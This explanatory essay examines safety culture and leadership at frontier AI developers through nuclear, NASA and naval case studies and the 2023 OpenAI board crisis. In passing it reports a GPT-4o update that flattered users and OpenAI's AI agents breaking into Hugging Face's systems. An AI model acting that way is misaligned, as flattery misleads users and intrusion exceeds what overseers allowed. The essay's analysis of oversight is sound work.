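# Safety culture and individual character in frontier AI developers

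## What safety culture and character mean in an AI company

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities and publish safety frameworks, which are rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. Governments have begun to regulate the field, but most of the time the companies still decide for themselves how much risk to accept. How they decide depends partly on their safety culture: the shared assumptions and habits that decide how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other goals. It also depends on the character of the people in charge, meaning their stable dispositions, such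 as honesty and willingness to give up power, as shown in conduct over time. (Philosophers and psychologists dispute how stable such dispositions really are.)

A fairly small case from April 2025 shows how much a company's rules can leave to judgment. OpenAI was preparing to update GPT-4o, then a main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users, but some of the in-house experts who chat with each model before release thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no rule for deciding between these results. The checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. OpenAI released the update, which validated users' doubts and fuelled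 their anger. The company began withdrawing it within days and then described the launch as "the wrong call".

People arguing about AI companies often conflate rules, culture, character and organisational design, which were separate in that decision. The rules were the list of tests that could block a launch. The culture was the unwritten habit of trusting numbers over impressions when the two disagreed. Character would have affected whether a doubtful tester pressed the point, and whether the person with the final word was willing to delay the launch. Organisational design determined who that person was and whether anyone else could stop the launch. OpenAI wrote only "we decided" in its account, so outsiders cannot tell how hard anyone objected or who overruled them. The company responded by promising to block launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. Under this new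 rule, somebody still has to judge when a tester's unease is serious enough to block a launch.

### The nuclear origin of the term

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. It used the phrase again in 1988, still without defining it. INSAG's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) then defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues get, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance".

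INSAG expected every operator to reply to this, "But this is what we do already". It therefore looked for tangible signs of attitudes that nobody can observe directly. It asked whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, whether rewards depend on output alone, and whether sanctions for error are so harsh that people hide their mistakes. In one of its examples, which applies almost unchanged to an AI launch, staff worry about a delay in restarting a reactor, and a manager can use the conversation to make clear that safety comes first. INSAG also insisted that good procedures are not enough if people carry them out mechanically.

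INSAG's wording never became standard. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail industry's safety body, lists several other definitions, including "the way we do things around here". INSAG's version has a drawback for judging companies because it describes only a good safety culture, so a careless organisation would have none at all. The definition given at the start is neutral. It covers any habitual way of treating risk, good or bad, and every organisation has one.

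### Schein's three levels

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, gave the most widely used account of what culture consists of. His *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, defines culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops while coping with its problems. These assumptions have worked well enough that the group considers them valid and teaches them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. Schein distinguished these assumptions from two layers of culture above them.

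The top layer consists of visible practices, which he called artifacts. In an AI company these include the safety report that accompanies a major launch and the chart of review committees. They are easy to observe but hard to interpret, because a long safety report may reflect real care or only habit.

Stated values lie below them. For example, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its ability to understand, align and secure its models must stay ahead of their growing capabilities. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, Schein (2010) warned that such statements may be rationalisations or aspirations. His example was Hewlett-Packard, which said it valued consensus and teamwork, while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

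The deepest layer of a company's culture consists of assumptions so familiar that members no longer notice them. A possible example comes from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 and says he led the writing of its launch safety reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error. The company calls this iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants standards closer to those of nuclear safety, according to NewsRadio 1000 KTOK's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its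 safety measures.

OpenAI openly supports iterative deployment, so in one sense it is a stated value. Robinson claims it rests on an unstated assumption that periodic failure is an acceptable way to learn. This is one departing employee's reading, and the company does not endorse it, but it fits Schein's account of how assumptions form. A leader proposes something, the group tries it, and it works. After enough repetitions, people forget that it was ever a proposal, and anyone who questions it seems ignorant or slightly mad.

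### Pressure, dissent and reliability

Production pressure is the pressure that deadlines, revenue and rivals put on time spent on safety. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* gives a typical description. According to people familiar with OpenAI, some staff who took security concerns to management came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a former researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in its security programme and that its recent actions show the programme working.

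Whether anyone resists such pressure depends a good deal on psychological safety, the shared belief in a team that members can admit errors or object without being punished. Edmondson (1999) introduced the term in this sense in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. It does not mean permissiveness or that everyone gets along, and Boston University's *Psychological Safety* includes her warning that a close-knit group can be less willing to disagree. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, described a loss of this belief. They wrote that they used to be able to disagree openly, and that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI reportedly dismissed them over alleged mishandling of sensitive information; the three deny that they were the source of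 a press leak.

A high-reliability organisation runs hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. The US nuclear navy is the usual example. NASA's shuttle programme is the usual contrast, because staff there gradually came to accept warning signs as normal when earlier ones did not end in disaster, a process called normalisation of deviance. No frontier developer has existed in its present form for long enough to qualify as a high-reliability organisation.

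"Reliability" also has a narrower engineering sense, in which a component is reliable if it does what its designer specified. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A component can work exactly as specified and still contribute to an accident through its interaction with people and other components. A model with excellent benchmark scores is reliable in this sense, but the scores do not establish that a company can release it safely.

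### Why nobody can install a culture

The same reasoning applies to organisations, and researchers with very different views of AI accept it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, worry about human extinction and list organisational failure, including weak safety culture and the suppression of internal concerns, as one of four main sources of catastrophe. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, regard talk of existential risk as a distraction, but they also argue that safety comes from the whole arrangement of people, incentives and technology rather than from any single part.

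Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner. It told regulators that the subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker was evidence enough. But the MAX-8 version differed in ways that pilots did not know about, so the tanker's record did not establish that it was safe, and fatal accidents followed. Importing a safety committee or a checklist from another industry carries a similar risk, because staff may follow the procedures without reducing any danger, which Kroll and colleagues call symbolic compliance.

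Schein's theory explains why an instruction from the top cannot fix the problem. Until a group has acted on a leader's belief and seen it succeed, the belief remains just something the leader wants. This is a particular disadvantage for safety, because people who see a launch go well conclude that launching was right, but they can't see the accident that a delay prevented. People also tend to reinterpret awkward evidence rather than give up their existing assumptions, because those assumptions spare them anxiety. In the MIT Sloan Management Review article, Schein argued that young companies still dominated by their founders have little chance of making the changes they need, even if someone identifies them. In older companies, change may require replacing many of the people who hold on to the old ways.

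David Manheim, who has written on building a safety culture for AI, thinks it is worth building because other safeguards depend on it. Audits and standards help people who care about safety, but become box-ticking where people don't, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. He sees several obstacles. Safety cultures usually rest on agreement about the risks, and there is no such agreement about AI. They grow where people face the danger themselves, but the worst AI risks are rare, in the future and mostly borne by others. They also rely on routines such as checklists and drills, which suit known, current hazards. And AI companies take their norms from academia, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that want to move fast.

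In place of those routines, he proposes regular exercises in foreseeing risks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and audits. Relying on audits is circular, since he also thinks they work best once a company already gives safety priority. His partial answer is that an audit can at least make a lack of safety common knowledge. That seems right, though it helps only if someone outside the company can act on the knowledge.

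### What is unusual about frontier developers

Nuclear operators could calculate their hazard, so INSAG could tell them to consult probabilistic safety analyses, which estimate how likely each chain of failures is. AI developers have much less settled science to consult. OpenAI wrote in its November 2026 account that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (training models to behave as intended) to prevent harm. It relies heavily on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, but conceded that an incident in July had shown that sandboxing alone is not enough. When the evidence is this thin, reasonable people can read the same test result differently, and their decisions depend more on culture and character.

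The companies also race one another, and they grow fast. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees" at OpenAI. Schein argues that a group with a short shared history and constantly changing membership has a weak culture by definition, even if its members have strong convictions. Founders have the most influence at this stage, so the character of a few leaders can matter more in a young company than at an old utility.

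Financial incentives also matter. INSAG advised nuclear plants not to base incentives on production alone. Employees of frontier developers often hold shares, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning stock market listings that, according to The Indian Express, would make them among the most valuable companies in the world. An employee who objects to a launch may therefore be arguing against a large personal gain. Employees also have a financial reason to prevent a disaster, since it would destroy the value of their shares, but that loss is uncertain and more distant than the gain.

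Finally, a developer can amend its own safety framework. Such changes can be improvements, as when OpenAI tightened its launch rules a week after the sycophancy episode. But INSAG placed legislation above company policy, with regulators who had their own funds and powers, so that a nuclear operator could not relax every requirement it found inconvenient.

### Two tests and the evidence for them

Two tests apply to any safeguard that depends on people, such as a written pledge, a committee with a veto or a chief executive's reputation for candour. A safeguard passes the pressure test if it holds when keeping it requires a sacrifice, and the turnover test if it still holds after the people who created it leave.

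A company shows whether it would choose safety over revenue only when it has to choose between them. OpenAI says it has paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and it accepts that its new requirements slow releases. These are real sacrifices, but OpenAI adopted the stricter requirements after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and while outside scrutiny was intense. A delay that lost it revenue before any public incident would be stronger evidence that it would choose safety.

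Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. The merger could bring safety into research earlier. It could also let one person trade safety against a deadline without anyone else hearing the argument, which is roughly why INSAG wanted independent safety units that report to senior management. How the company handles its next disputed launch would be better evidence of the merger's effect than the organisation chart. Departures at the top matter more than departures lower down, because stable leaders can pass on a strong culture even when junior staff change quickly.

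Outsiders can judge a company's safety culture by whether it accepts delays, gives resources to safety work and keeps its promises, and by how it treats people who object. Each of these signs can mislead, since a company may delay a product because it is unfinished or dismiss an objector for unrelated misconduct. Resources are easier to count. One person familiar with the matter told The Indian Express that an OpenAI executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. The timing also matters, because staff had reportedly been raising security concerns since before late 2022. A pattern across several years and several leaders is better evidence than any single sign.

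Stated values alone prove little because they are easy to state, and careful and careless companies can publish the same ones. They are still useful for comparison with a company's conduct. In advice reproduced in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, Schein recommends looking for places where behaviour conflicts with stated values, then finding out what is driving the behaviour.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer of embedded outside evaluators with employee-level access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four third-party assessors, which test a developer's models or inspect its safety practices. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, an outside researcher, complained in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces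 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. So far OpenAI has kept part of the promise, and critics can identify what is missing because Altman publicly specified the level of access.

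## NASA's shuttle programme and the US nuclear navy

NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, killing seven astronauts each time. On earlier flights, engineers had seen the faults that destroyed both shuttles, but managers kept approving launches. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955 and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Both were US government organisations with skilled engineers and many safety rules, so talent and rules alone can't explain the difference. People who want AI developers to be more cautious often point to the nuclear side of this comparison, as David Robinson did when he called for AI laboratories to work more like nuclear plants.

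### How O-ring damage became acceptable

The shuttle's solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints to keep hot gas inside. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary ring as backup. Tests in 1977 showed that ignition pressure opened the joint slightly, although the designers had expected it to close it. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, concluded that the rings would still seal.

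The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the following years in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found the same cycle repeating. A sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. At each review the engineers judged the new damage against what the previous review had accepted instead of against the original design, so the standard moved a long way between 1977 and 1986 without anyone deciding to move it that far.

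On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring, though the design allowed for no erosion. Engineers blamed the putty that shielded the ring and changed it, and the rings on the next flights came back undamaged. When the erosion returned, tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material and still seal. NASA then waived the requirements on the rings, which made it acceptable to fly with a little erosion, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. In 1985 gas got past a primary ring and eroded the backup as well. NASA responded with a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

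The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to the logic of these reviews. Gas had burned a third of the way through one ring, and officials had called this a safety factor of three. But the designers never meant the ring to burn, so any burning showed that the engineers did not understand the joint.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that competent people missed this partly because NASA treated the shuttle, an experimental vehicle, as an operational one. Many parts had problems on every mission, so one more anomaly did not look like a warning. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, explains that information also got lost between the layers of the organisation, a problem Vaughan calls "structural secrecy".

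The night before the Challenger launch, forecasters expected the temperature to fall to 22°F (about −5.5°C), according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, had badly damaged the O-rings, and Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for at least that temperature. NASA managers challenged the evidence, with some justification, because one flight at 75°F had also shown damage. But the engineers' charts mostly left out the flights with no damage. The commission later included those flights and found ring damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four colder ones. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a vice-president signed it.

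### Whether the managers did anything wrong

Vaughan rejected the account given by the press and the commission, in which managers knew the danger and overrode the engineers to keep to a schedule. In Psych Safety's summary of her argument, no one broke the rules or knowingly risked lives. NASA's people fixed one problem after another, as she put it in Astronomy, "until accepting the failure was normal and routine for them".

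If Vaughan is right, the case counts against any safeguard that relies on character, since conscientious people following procedure produced the disaster. McDonald, in his own account, puts more weight on pressure from NASA and from Thiokol's management. Vaughan's account is much better at explaining the nine years of approvals, most of them uncontested. It is less convincing about the final evening, when engineers said plainly that they did not want to launch and their managers overruled them. McDonald and several of his colleagues showed plenty of character that evening, but they had no power to stop the launch.

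### Foam strikes, deadlines and dependent safety staff

The shuttle's external fuel tank had a coat of insulating foam, and the design rules did not allow it to shed any. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris from the tank destroyed more than 300 heat-resistant tiles, according to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*. The shuttle landed safely and continued to do so on later flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) concluded that foam may have come off on every mission. One wedge of foam, near the strut that held the shuttle's nose to the tank, had come off on about 10 per cent of the flights for which visual evidence was available. NASA came to treat foam damage as something to repair between flights.

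In October 2002 a piece from that wedge hit one of the boosters. Managers ordered a study but declined to classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, and shuttles kept flying before the study was complete. In January 2003 another piece hit Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers tried three times to get images of the wing in orbit, and managers turned them down. The board found that the engineers had to prove there was a danger before they could get the images that might have proved it. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February.

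The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) put much of the blame on schedule pressure. NASA had promised to complete a core part of the International Space Station by February 2004, and a manager had sent colleagues a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board also faulted the position of the safety staff, who depended on the shuttle programme for their funding and were largely silent during Columbia's last flight. It recommended a technical authority with independent funding and sole power to waive technical requirements. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's finding that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

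The board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker confirmation of her theory than it seems, because she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. The facts about the foam, however, don't depend on her theory. When a large piece of foam came off during the first flight after the Columbia accident, in 2005, NASA stopped flying for about a year. The shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia and retired in 2011 without NASA losing a third orbiter.

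The board noted that the Navy's reactor programme had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people since 1996, while NASA had no comparable training.

### Rickover's control and the order that replaced it

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's reactor programme from the late 1940s until 1982. He personally interviewed the officers who applied, often harshly, and turned many down. Those he accepted studied reactor theory and then trained on a working reactor on land before going to sea. Commanders of nuclear ships wrote to him directly about their problems. His representatives in the shipyards reported to him, so a yard manager who was behind schedule could not silence them. He went along on the first sea trials of most of the nuclear submarines, so he shared the risk he was approving.

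Rickover also held posts in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so neither could easily overrule him. Allies in Congress helped him stay almost two decades past the normal retirement age, and opponents in the Navy complained that he blocked ideas he disliked. In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, censured him for accepting gifts worth more than $67,000 from General Dynamics, a submarine builder. Rickover answered that his conscience was clear and that no gift had ever affected a decision. Even if that is true, he was less strict about the ordinary rules on gifts than about reactors, and an organisation that trusts a leader's character in one area should not assume it can trust it in every other.

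The nuclear navy was built so closely around Rickover that it looked likely to fail the turnover test. President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982, just after Rickover retired, and Congress later put its terms into law. The order gave the programme's director an eight-year term, far longer than most senior Navy postings. It kept the director answerable to both the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy, so an admiral who wants a ship at sea quickly can't simply get the director's objection overruled inside the Navy. It also made the same office responsible for a reactor from design to disposal, so the office can't leave the problems of a bad design to someone else.

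These protections have limits. The two secretaries can shorten or extend the director's term, and Admiral John Richardson left in 2015, after about three years, to become head of the Navy. The programme has also had serious lapses. In 2014 the Navy disclosed that sailors at a training site in South Carolina had cheated on qualification exams, and it expelled dozens of them. A sailor reported the cheating, which is some evidence that people there could still speak up, but it seems to have gone on for years before that.

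Even so, the clean reactor record has continued for more than four decades after Rickover left, under directors with very different personalities. This is about as strong as evidence can be that a safety record can survive changes of leadership. It is harder to tell which feature of the programme produced the record. Rickover told Congress in 1979 that people always hoped he had some simple gimmick, but that each part of his programme depended on all the others. A developer that copied only the eight-year term might gain very little.

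### SUBSAFE and the burden of proof

The submarine USS Thresher sank during deep-diving tests in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. According to the Navy's inquiry, a pipe joint had probably failed and let in water, though investigators still dispute the sequence. Before the dive, the shipyard had tested a sample of the joints and found about 14 per cent of those substandard, but did not test the rest. The flooding probably caused the reactor to shut down, and the operating rules of the time did not allow a quick restart. This illustrates Leveson's point that reliable components are not enough for safety, since a rule that protected the reactor made it harder to save the ship.

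The Navy created the SUBSAFE programme within months. It deliberately covers only the parts that keep the sea out and the parts that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. For each part, the Navy requires a record of materials, tests and inspections that somebody else can check. Without that record, the part is not certified, however confident the builders are. The manager who has to deliver the submarine cannot waive a technical requirement without the agreement of an independent engineering authority, and a separate safety office carries out audits.

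Under SUBSAFE, missing data counts against the people who want to go ahead. Thiokol's engineers were in the opposite position in 1986, when they had to show in one evening, with patchy data, that launching Challenger was unsafe.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. Kroll and colleagues count USS Scorpion as a covered ship, lost in 1968 after the Navy cut its overhaul short to return it to service. But the Navy told Congress in 2003 that Scorpion had never been certified, which would mean the sinking was not a failure of the certified process. The case still suggests that Cold War demands could easily postpone safety work, even soon after the loss of the Thresher. Some of the later improvement must also be due to better designs and materials rather than to SUBSAFE.

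### The civilian industry polices itself

The Navy's methods spread to civilian power plants after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first commander of the Navy's first nuclear submarine. INPO sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site, then grades the plant. It shares the grade with other chief executives in the industry but not with the public. The utilities had a selfish reason to cooperate, because another accident at one badly run plant could have shut down every plant.

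*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance*, from the industry's lobby group, NEI, credits both INPO and a strong independent regulator with contributing to a 20-year improvement in plant performance. Their effects are hard to separate. The regulator has been less forceful about culture itself. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had declared a good safety culture important in 2011 but had not required one.

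Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, shows how this system can fail. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the pressurised coolant. Staff had seen boric acid deposits for years and had grown used to them, much as NASA had with the foam. The regulator had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the owner run the reactor until February. The regulator's inspector general found that concern for the company's finances had played a large part in that decision. The owner later admitted that employees had given the regulator false information, and paid $28 million to settle the criminal case.

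In 2002 INPO had existed for more than 20 years and the regulator had legal powers, yet both missed the problem. Defenders can point out that the industry changed its inspections afterwards and that the lining held, though that was partly luck.

### Whether culture predicts safety

Case studies are limited because investigators look for a bad culture after an accident and generally find one, while nobody investigates organisations that had the same faults but no accident. An earlier review for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reported that evidence linking culture to safety was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones.

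For *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014), Morrow, Koves and Barnes surveyed staff in summer 2010 at 63 nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those operating in the United States. They invited 6,333 people and got 2,876 usable responses, an average of 46 per site. Participants rated 60 statements, including one that nuclear safety takes priority over production goals at their station. The researchers then compared each site's average score with its performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

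The figures below are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative value means that sites with better scores had fewer problems.

| Measure of trouble at the site | 2010 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −.37 | −.27 |
| Allegations made to the regulator | −.21 (not significant) | −.36 |
| Events due to human error | −.36 | −.22 (not significant) |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −.27 | −.45 |
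| Power lost to unplanned events | −.11 (not significant) | −.31 |
| Workplace accidents | .01 (not significant) | −.25 (not significant) |

Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The significant correlations ranged from −.26 to −.45, so the survey accounted for only roughly 7 to 21 per cent of the differences between sites.

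These results do not prove that culture causes safety. The survey took place once, so staff at a site having a bad year may just have been unhappier. Good management could improve both the scores and the machinery. Several of the outcomes are inspectors' findings about human behaviour, which overlap with what the survey measures. The workplace accident rate had no significant link with the scores, though such accidents are rare and may have little to do with reactor safety. No American reactor melted down during the study, so the study can't show whether culture prevents meltdowns. INPO owned the survey data and employed one of the researchers.

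Three statements dealt with personal responsibility, such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Almost everybody agreed strongly, with an average of 6.54 out of 7, and the answers had little relation to how a site performed. Performance was much more closely related to whether staff in general questioned things and reported problems promptly. Asking people at an AI company whether they personally care about safety would probably be just as uninformative.

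Many studies in the wider research on workplaces surveyed workers about safety climate, meaning their perceptions of safety policies and practices, and then compared the results with injuries that had already happened. Those studies could not show whether climate predicts later injuries. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) examined each direction separately in a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. Climate measured across a group or site correlated at −.24 with later injuries, based on 11 samples with a combined size of about 450. Injuries correlated at −.29 with later climate, based on 10 samples. Injuries therefore seem to affect workers' perceptions of safety at least as strongly as those perceptions predict injuries.

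The correlation between safety climate and later injuries also varied across settings, with a likely true range of −.65 to .18, so in some workplaces there may be no link at all. The surveys predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, which is a reason not to rely on an old survey at a company that changes quickly. Frightened workers also hide injuries, which makes a bad workplace look safe. Of the things the surveys asked about, perceived management commitment to safety was the most robust predictor.

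*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) pooled studies of individuals and groups. Individual knowledge and motivation had the strongest links with safe behaviour, but the group's shared climate had the strongest link with accidents and injuries. If that carries over to AI companies, hiring careful people should help with everyday conduct, but the group around them should matter more for preventing serious accidents.

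### Perrow, Sagan and high-reliability theory

Researchers who studied aircraft carriers, power grids and nuclear plants built a theory of how some organisations avoid disasters. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises the five habits they identified. These organisations treat a lack of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They consider several interpretations of an event, maintain a small group with a detailed picture of current operations, and rehearse their response to surprises. They also let any member raise an alarm and halt work.

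The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems where parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and failures spread before anyone can step in. Williams and Yampolskiy explain in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) that staff on the spot need freedom to deal with surprises, but fast-spreading failures call for tight central control. Perrow thought no organisation could have both. High-reliability theorists reply that a strong common culture makes both possible, because the centre can set the goals and train everyone in them, then let people on the spot decide.

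The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found more near misses than the optimistic theory would predict. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway. Sagan argued that extra safety devices can create new accidents in this way, and that organisations learn slowly because they have reasons to hide embarrassing failures. The second argument matters for the nuclear navy because outsiders know its record mainly through the Navy itself.

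High-reliability researchers answer that they described how some organisations do much better than expected, and never claimed to have abolished accidents. This is fair, but it leaves the theory hard to test. If a model organisation has an accident, the theory's defenders can say that it had already stopped being a high-reliability organisation. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because an inevitable accident may still be thousands of years away.

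Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the theories by considering how organisations change over time. A careful organisation stays safe for a while, and its good record encourages people to take shortcuts. Practice drifts away from procedure, and nobody notices until an emergency requires everyone to follow it exactly. This explanation fits Davis-Besse well but Challenger less so, because according to Vaughan, NASA's people followed the procedures and the standard itself drifted.

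### What carries over to AI

The nuclear navy had advantages that no frontier developer has. Its engineers knew what a reactor accident was and could work out how one might start, whereas AI developers disagree about what the worst hazards are. Its only customer was the state, which paid for delays, and no competitor could take its business during safety checks. AI developers answer to investors and are racing one another. INPO's founders also faced less competition, because most utilities then had regional monopolies, so they lost little by telling each other about their mistakes.

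But NASA also had a single state customer and no commercial rival, and its engineers could measure the damage to the burnt O-rings. Budgets and promised dates still created enough pressure to compromise safety. Freeing a developer from competition would not automatically make it careful, although competition very likely makes safety worse.

Kroll and colleagues think that people in AI exaggerate how special their technology is. They treat Challenger as the extreme case of an organisation that allowed dissent and gained nothing from it. They argue that critics need protection, access to information and real power over the decision. Appointing an official sceptic is not enough, because experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when the group knows that the dissent is a formality. Their closest parallel to the O-rings is Silicon Valley Bank, which ran a stress test that showed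 it was vulnerable to rising interest rates. Its risk staff responded by changing the assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank collapsed.

The paper's lessons come almost entirely from organisations that failed. Plenty of technology companies rush their work and dislike bad news without causing a catastrophe, so these cases reveal plausible dangers but not how often they lead to disaster. The paper's one encouraging example comes from Google and other large internet companies, where engineers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have. If the service exceeds that limit, new features have to wait. Executives can override this, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards.

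Advance commitment of this kind would have helped Thiokol's engineers, who had to argue for a temperature limit on the eve of the launch. Committing in advance is easier for downtime, though, because outages are frequent, easy to count and bad for business. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's own interests, the constraint has to come from outside the company. Rickover's successors have such a constraint because they answer to a second boss in a different government department.

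## OpenAI's board and its chief executive, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 so that its structure would constrain the pursuit of profit. When it needed investors' money in 2019, its leaders created a for-profit subsidiary and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors had a duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most work) benefits all of humanity, but no duty to protect investors' returns.

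OpenAI's independent directors, who made up most of the board, held no shares in the company. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and under bylaws from 2016 a majority could also remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors left during 2023 and nobody replaced them, so by November four votes out of six were enough.

The directors worked part-time and learned about the company mostly from its executives. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist investors, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But she said the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. A chief executive who was not candid could therefore prevent the board from overseeing the company effectively, even if its legal powers stayed the same.

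### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, at about noon in California, the board dismissed Sam Altman in a video call. The four directors behind the decision were McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. In OpenAI's (2023) announcement, they wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours, followed by three senior researchers.

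By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return. According to The Verge, they agreed in principle to resign, then missed the deadline. Executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever later testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The remaining directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the companies did not merge. Sutskever remembers other directors supporting the idea. Toner disputes this in a public correction quoted by Marketing AI Institute.

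On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as chief executive.

On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. By then 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

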